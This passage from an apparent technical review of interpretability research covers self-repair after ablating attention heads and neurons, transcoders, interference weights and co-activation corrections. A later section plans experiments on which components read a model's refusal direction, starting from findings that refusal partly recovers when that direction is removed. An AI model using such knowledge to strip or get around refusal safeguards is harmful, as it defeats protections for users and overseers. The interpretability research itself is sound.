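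L11H10, the other negative name mover, was an exception. As the dose fell, its contribution first decreased and then increased. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that it reads the core largely through L10H7, so they added L10H7 to the core and changed all three heads together. The response became almost linear. A straight line now explained 97% of the variance, up from 41%, and its slope changed from −0.07 to −0.27. This supports their explanation, although the new slope measures the response to three heads instead of two.

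Excluding L11H10 raises the query correlation from 0.82 to 0.92. The researchers had a reason to exclude the head, but they found that reason after seeing the head's response, so 0.82 is the safer figure.

### Why removing one component can understate its role

Counterweights can make an important component look unimportant, as neuron C did with head 2 in the hand-worked example. Removing the component also reduces the opposition to it, which is one form of self-repair.

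McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that removing one attention layer can make another compensate, which is a form of self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured self-repair as the difference between the actual change in a logit and the change in the removed head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

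In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, for example, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed three name mover heads from GPT-2 small, and the logit difference of 2.57 changed by only 0.28. When they also removed the eight backup name movers, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects.

### Competing explanations

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. It varied greatly between tokens, and removing a head sometimes improved the prediction. They attributed part of the effect, possibly 30%, to the final normalisation. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to a logit of 15, and removing it makes the normalisation multiply everything by 1.02. The logit becomes 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, so it falls by only 0.21 even though no later component changes its output. Rushing and Nanda also found small sets of MLP neurons that normally erase part of an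 earlier component's output and erase less when that component is removed.

Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant components that become important after a failure. Their method removes each candidate twice, once from the intact model and once after removing the name movers, and ranks candidates by how much the effect of removal grows. It ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. They also prove that, in the intact model, a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant component.

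According to Ahmad and colleagues, a counterweight has the same slope before and after the intervention. What looks like repair is its usual response to a weaker signal, so nothing has to switch on. Neuron L27.n4228 in Qwen contributes −0.77 normally and −0.36 when the core's signal is absent. The rise of 0.41 looks like help, but the neuron still opposes the correct answer. They also attribute some of the noise in earlier studies to ablations that give each prompt a different dose. In GPT-2, replacing L9H6 with its average output gave 40% of pairs a dose outside the range from −1 to 1.

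In their experiments, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the audited changes. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda, because swapping in another activation doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream the way deleting a component often does.

A dormant backup and a counterweight can also look the same in an ordinary ablation. In Mistral, the fitted line for L24.n4907 has an intercept of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093, so the neuron contributes about 0.002 in the unaltered model and 0.095 when the core's signal is absent. Someone who measured only those two points could easily call it a backup that switched on. Its weight score is high (z = 13.7), so weight scores might identify a reader that patching the intact model would miss, although this is only one neuron from a preselected list.

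Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, provide evidence that there is more than one mechanism. They removed heads that copy the correct name and split the resulting loss exactly:

final loss = removed contribution − released suppression − backup response − normalisation effect

In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest heads produced 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.32 came from heads that normally suppress the copied name, 0.51 from other heads and MLPs, and the rest from normalisation. The contribution from the suppressing heads closely matches the counterweight explanation.

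The backup response is harder to explain as a graded response to reading the direction directly. In Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues removed the copying heads' output only from the inputs of selected later heads. The suppressing heads then suppressed less, so they read that output directly. The backup heads' contributions barely changed or fell slightly, so these heads must respond to other changes that follow the removal. Comparing their weights with the copying heads' output would probably be a poor way to find them. The researchers didn't vary how much of the output they removed, so the backup heads could still respond gradually to those other changes.

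Larger models may compensate less for an ablation. When the copying heads' contribution fell by 0.5 logits, the smallest Pythia model tested (410 million parameters) compensated fully, while in the 12-billion-parameter model about 0.38 logits of the loss remained. Single ablations might therefore be less misleading in larger models, but this result covers only one kind of sentence. Even in the largest model, preventing selected backup heads from adjusting increased the loss by about 0.30 logits in a related test.

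### Repeating the test on refusal

Ahmad and colleagues conjecture that counterweights might explain why refusal partly recovers after researchers remove the refusal direction. To test this, we would first need many pairs of harmful and harmless requests that are otherwise as similar as possible. The margin could compare words that begin refusals with words that begin compliant answers.

We would change the residual stream's projection onto the refusal direction at one layer and token, instead of changing a core neuron. Suppose this projection is 6 on a harmful request and 2 on its harmless partner. Removing the direction sets it to 0. On the harmful request, this is a dose of −2, which is well beyond the harmless value and outside the range where the straight-line fit held. Setting the projection to 4, the midpoint, would remove the difference between the two requests without reversing it.

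The true-or-false signal also came from one or two neurons with fixed output vectors, whereas many components write the refusal direction, so later layers could add it back after the intervention. We would have to record the projection onto this direction in each later layer to check that the full intended change lasted. To measure how strongly each component reads the direction directly, we could give the changed residual stream to one component at a time.

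The candidates should come from a random sample of later neurons and heads, including ones with low weight scores and ones whose outputs have no obvious connection to refusal. Each head would need separate scores for its queries, keys and values. It would also help to record each candidate's own activation, so that a component that responds without affecting the answer still counts as a reader.

Testing several doses between 1 and 0 would be especially useful. If a component's contribution changed steadily over that range, the result would fit the counterweight explanation. If the contribution stayed flat until most of the refusal signal was gone and then rose sharply, the component would be a backup that switches on.

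## Learned features: correcting weight scores with activation data

Patching every candidate reader at several doses takes a lot of compute. Running the model on ordinary text, recording what is active, and using the records to adjust the weight scores takes much less. Researchers developed these corrections mainly for learned features, which are used in place of a model's neurons and are usually easier to interpret.

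### Transcoders

A single MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, and a single concept may involve many neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, dealt with this by training a wider network, called a transcoder, to imitate an MLP. For an input n, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc n + b_enc)

output = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, which reads the stream with one row of W_enc and writes one column of W_dec. Training penalises both the difference from the real MLP's output and the total activation, so only a few features are active on each token. In GPT-2 small, a transcoder has 24,576 features, while the MLP it approximates has 3,072 neurons.

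Let d_i be the write vector of an earlier feature and e_j the read vector of a later one. If we treat the normalisation as a constant scaling, the earlier feature adds

z_i × (d_i · e_j)

to the later feature's input at the same token. The dot product comes from the weights and is the same for every text, while z_i depends on the text. If the dot product is 0.5 and z_i is 4, the earlier feature adds 2. This may not be enough to activate the later feature. If everything else adds up to −3, its input is −1 and ReLU sets its activation to zero.

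When a head carries the signal from one token to another, the connection becomes e_jᵀ W_O W_V d_i, multiplied by the head's attention weight. Dunefsky and colleagues treat the attention weights as fixed, so their method doesn't cover signals that change where a head attends.

We can score a refusal direction r in the same way, as r · e_j. This is simpler than scoring a gated neuron, which reads with two vectors, but the score describes the transcoder, not the MLP.

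### Weights and activations in GPT-2

GPT-2 small usually completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a number above 37. Dunefsky and colleagues ran 100 prompts of this kind, one for each two-digit ending, and picked the features in MLP 10 whose activations varied most. They then traced these features back through head L9H1 to features in the first MLP, once using the activations and once using only the weights.

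Both rankings led to features that respond to two-digit numbers. Only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers, so this agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the researchers had already used activations to choose the head and the later features. The test shows that researchers can use weights to find the right inputs to a known part of a circuit, which is easier than finding the part itself.

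The researchers also tried to work out what nine randomly chosen features respond to without seeing any of the text that activated them. They could use the weights and, with some restrictions, the activations. They got five right, two mostly right and two wrong. For example, they correctly guessed that a feature with connections from features for semicolons, surnames, years and opening parentheses responds to semicolons in academic citations.

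Another of the nine features shows how a transcoder can be inaccurate. Its activation was 20.0 on "He was caught" and 0.8 on "He caught the ball". When transcoders replaced all the earlier MLPs, the activations were 16.5 and 9.0. The transcoders had lost much of the distinction between the two uses of "caught", so connections computed from them would miss it too.

### Large connections that the model never uses

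Ameisen and colleagues (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) describe a more general problem, which they call interference. Two features can have a strong connection but never be active together, so the connection never affects the model.

Superposition causes interference, because features that outnumber the stream's dimensions can't all be perpendicular. Suppose five features share two dimensions and point to the corners of a regular pentagon. A component that reads one of them with a weight of 1 also reads its two neighbours with a weight of 0.31 and the other two with −0.81, even if those four are irrelevant to what it computes.

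Ameisen and colleagues took 1,000 transcoder features from an 18-layer language model and checked their connections against activations on about 150 million tokens. Each feature could write to several layers. Even among positive connections above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active on the same token. Some of these pairs may be active together on rarer text, but a connection can be much stronger than random directions would produce by chance and still be unused.

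A higher threshold may not separate useful weights from interfering ones. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained small networks to pass 128 features through 16 dimensions and found that the two kinds of weight overlapped in size. In a simpler network, they could tell them apart by training it twice from different random starting points. The useful weights were positive both times, while the interfering ones were unrelated between the two networks. Checking the readers of one direction in a large language model this way would take a great deal of compute, because the model would have to be trained again.

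### Weighting a connection by co-activation

Ameisen and colleagues correct for interference by multiplying each connection by a measure of how active the two features are together. They call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA. For a source feature i and a target feature j with activations a_i and a_j, it is

TWERA_ij = (E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]) × V_ij

V_ij is the connection computed from the weights, and E is an average over all tokens in a dataset. The fraction is the source's average activation, counting each token in proportion to the target's activation. If the source and target are never active on the same token, the score is zero, however large V_ij is.

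Suppose a target feature has an activation of 1 on 100 tokens and 0 everywhere else. Source A has an activation of 1 on one of those tokens, and source B has an activation of 2 on 80 of them.

| Source | Weight V | Average activation when the target is active | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Source A has six times the weight, but source B has about 27 times the corrected score.

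The correction gave results that were easier to interpret for a feature that makes the 18-layer model name a game. Many of the feature's largest raw connections had no clear link to games. The corrected ranking removed many unrelated features and kept a similar game-naming feature and one for ultimate frisbee.

Another option is to leave the weights unchanged and look only at features active in one domain. On 10,000 addition problems, this left 2,931 features in the 18-layer model, and most of the connections between them made sense. A search for refusal readers could similarly start with features active on harmful requests and closely matched harmless ones.

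### Problems with the correction

The correction can also give a high score to a connection with a very small weight. If V is 0.01 and the source's average activation is 50, the score is 0.5, close to source B's. Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small weights had strong corrected scores, so the correction does more than remove interference.

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) object in *Circuit Insights* that scores which depart this far from the weights are sensitive to the choice of dataset. Their method keeps only connections whose raw weights are outliers, typically at least three standard deviations from the mean, and uses them to predict which tokens activate a feature. It then runs the model on each predicted token and discards the wrong predictions. The method needs no large dataset, but it works only for features that respond to particular tokens regardless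 of context. A feature for harmful requests probably depends too much on context for the method to work.

The objection matters most if we want to know how a model will behave on unfamiliar prompts. For example, a ranking from ordinary harmful requests might not hold for requests written to get around refusal. But if we want to find which heads and MLPs read the refusal direction on a particular set of harmful prompts, the score should depend on those prompts.

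Inhibition seems to be a more serious problem. If a source reliably switches its target off, the two are never active together, so TWERA is zero even though the connection works. A search based on this score could miss components that the refusal direction suppresses, such as ones that would otherwise help the model comply.

A small language model provides a direct check on how well such corrections work. In the Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) expanded a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million connections between tokens, positions, features and output words. They then estimated how much each connection changes the model's predictions. For a connection of weight w to the logit of one word, this effect is

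½ w² E[s² p(1 − p)]

where s is the source's activation and p is the probability that the model gives the word. A large weight has little effect if the word is never plausible when the source is active. With s = 1, for instance, a weight of 3 to a word with a probability of 0.0001 has an effect of 0.00045, while a weight of 1 to a word with a probability of 0.2 has an effect of 0.08.

The token "IN" shows this in the real model. Its largest direct connection is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection had roughly a thousandth of the effect of the most effective connections from "IN", and its small effect made the predictions worse.

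Removing the 70% of connections with the smallest effects raised the model's average loss by only about 0.01 nats, from about 3.4. Choosing which connections to remove by their size instead raised the loss far more at every level of pruning. A modified form of the co-activation correction gave results quite similar to those from ranking by effect, which is good evidence that activation data can improve a ranking based on weights. But the model has a single layer and no normalisation, and even there tens of millions of useful connections remained.

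Turner and colleagues also account for inhibition. They remove the source's contribution from the target's input and recompute the target's activation, rather than checking whether the target is active. This counts target features that the source had switched off. The method helped explain a feature that is active on newlines in code despite a small direct weight from the newline token. Attention provides the signal that activates the feature, and strong negative weights from other whitespace tokens keep it off on those tokens.

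### Splitting the weights themselves

Transcoders replace an MLP with a different network. Parameter decomposition instead splits the model's own weight matrices into simple parts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each matrix as

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each component reads direction v_c and writes direction u_c. This looks like the singular value decomposition that Merullo and colleagues used on the name mover circuit, but the directions needn't be perpendicular and there can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns. The components are trained so that only a few are necessary on any given input. The others must be removable in any combination, including combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible.

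In a test on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, many attention components spanned several heads. If refusal works the same way, one component that reads the direction could span several heads, and ranking the heads individually could make each look weak.

To compare what different parts of an attention layer copy, Bushnaq and colleagues used a data-weighted cosine similarity between OV matrices. Such a score gives more weight to directions in which the activations are large. For two OV matrices A and B, one way to write it is

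similarity = tr(AΣBᵀ) / √(tr(AΣAᵀ) × tr(BΣBᵀ)), where Σ = E[n nᵀ]

Here n is the normalised input and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Suppose A copies both dimensions of a two-dimensional stream unchanged, while B copies the first and flips the sign of the second. Their ordinary cosine similarity is 0. If the activations have a mean square of 9 in the first dimension and 1 in the second, and the two are uncorrelated, the weighted similarity is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. The matrices write mostly the same output on this data, even though they look unrelated from their weights alone.

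*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) adds a gate g_c to each component. The gate is 1 on tokens where the component takes part in the computation and 0 elsewhere, so the component writes

g_c (v_c · x) u_c

The method learns the gates and the components together with a set of features in the residual stream. To find connections, it scores a pair of components by

E[g_2 g_1 (v_1 · x)] × (u_1 · v_2)

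The first factor is the first component's average activity on tokens where both gates are open, so this is another co-activation correction. Unlike TWERA, it doesn't divide by how often the second component is active. The second factor measures how well the first component's output aligns with what the second one reads.

The researchers split all of GPT-2 small's attention and MLP matrices into 442,368 components and tested the method on the circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John. A component of the duplicate-token head L3H0 and one of the induction head L5H5 were among the strongest inputs to the values of the S-inhibition head L8H6. The receiving components responded to names and pronouns, and more strongly to repeated ones. This matches the account from path patching, although the training used no information about the circuit.

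The researchers also removed one query component and one key component of L8H6 from the weights, which greatly reduced the head's attention to the position it normally attends to in these sentences. Removing a similar pair from L5H5 suppressed its induction pattern. These are causal tests of where the heads attend, but as with induction, the researchers already knew what the circuit should look like.

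Some components were also less specific than the circuit seems to require. One component in L5H5 responded to any token after a name, but the task requires the token after "John".

It is unclear whether parameter decomposition works well enough in the larger models that researchers use to study refusal. In one test, a language model had to pick out which of five texts didn't activate a component. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. For an attention matrix in Qwen3 8B, the language model was right 57% of the time with the gated method and 22% with the method of Bushnaq and colleagues. The gated components are therefore often recognisable in a model of this size, but the test covered only one of its matrices.

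### Applying the correction to a refusal direction

The tests above use tokens, learned features and weight components, not a refusal direction found as a difference in means, so they don't show how well the correction would work for refusal. We can easily adapt the calculation by replacing the source's write vector with the refusal direction, scaled to length one, and its activation with c, the amount of the direction at each token. A feature's activation has a natural zero, but c usually isn't zero on harmless prompts, so we should measure c relative to its average on those prompts.

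For the value input of a head, the corrected score is the formula from the two hand-worked heads, OV gain × Σ_j A_ij c_j, averaged over prompts. Head 1 had an OV gain of 3 and head 2 had a gain of 0.5, and the direction had size 2 at the instruction token only. Suppose head 2 always gives that token an attention weight of 0.9, while head 1 gives it 0.02 on nine prompts out of ten and 0.6 on the tenth. Head 1's average attention is 0.078, so head 1 scores about 0.47 and head 2 scores 0.9. If head 1 instead gave the token 0.6 on half of the prompts and 0.02 on the rest, it would score 1.86 and rank first. Because the ranking can depend on the mix of prompts, we should compute the scores separately for different kinds of harmful request and check whether the ranking changes.

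Queries need a different correction, because a head's attention pattern depends only on the differences between tokens' attention scores. We would have to record how much (W_Q r) · k_j varies across the tokens the head attends to, where k_j is the key at token j.

For a neuron that reads the direction with its up weights, the score is the size of its weight on the direction multiplied by the average size of c × Swish(gate input). Multiplying before averaging is important. Suppose c is 2 on half of the tokens, where the gate is closed, and 0 on the other half, where Swish(gate input) is 3. Multiplying the separate averages, 1 and 1.5, would give a substantial response. The average of the product is close to zero, which is correct because the direction is never present when the gate is open.

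This score would still miss a neuron whose gate the direction closes. Suppose other content gives a neuron a gate input of 3 and an up input of 2, and the refusal direction adds −6 to the gate input and nothing to the up input. On harmful prompts, the gate input is then −3 and the activation is about −0.3, so the neuron looks inactive. Without the direction, its activation would be 5.7.

The solution, which Turner and colleagues used, is to subtract the direction's contribution from the stored input and recompute the activation. This gives each neuron's exact direct response on each token, including the effects of both its gate and up weights, without rerunning the rest of the model. When the stored inputs are available, there is little reason to use an averaged approximation.
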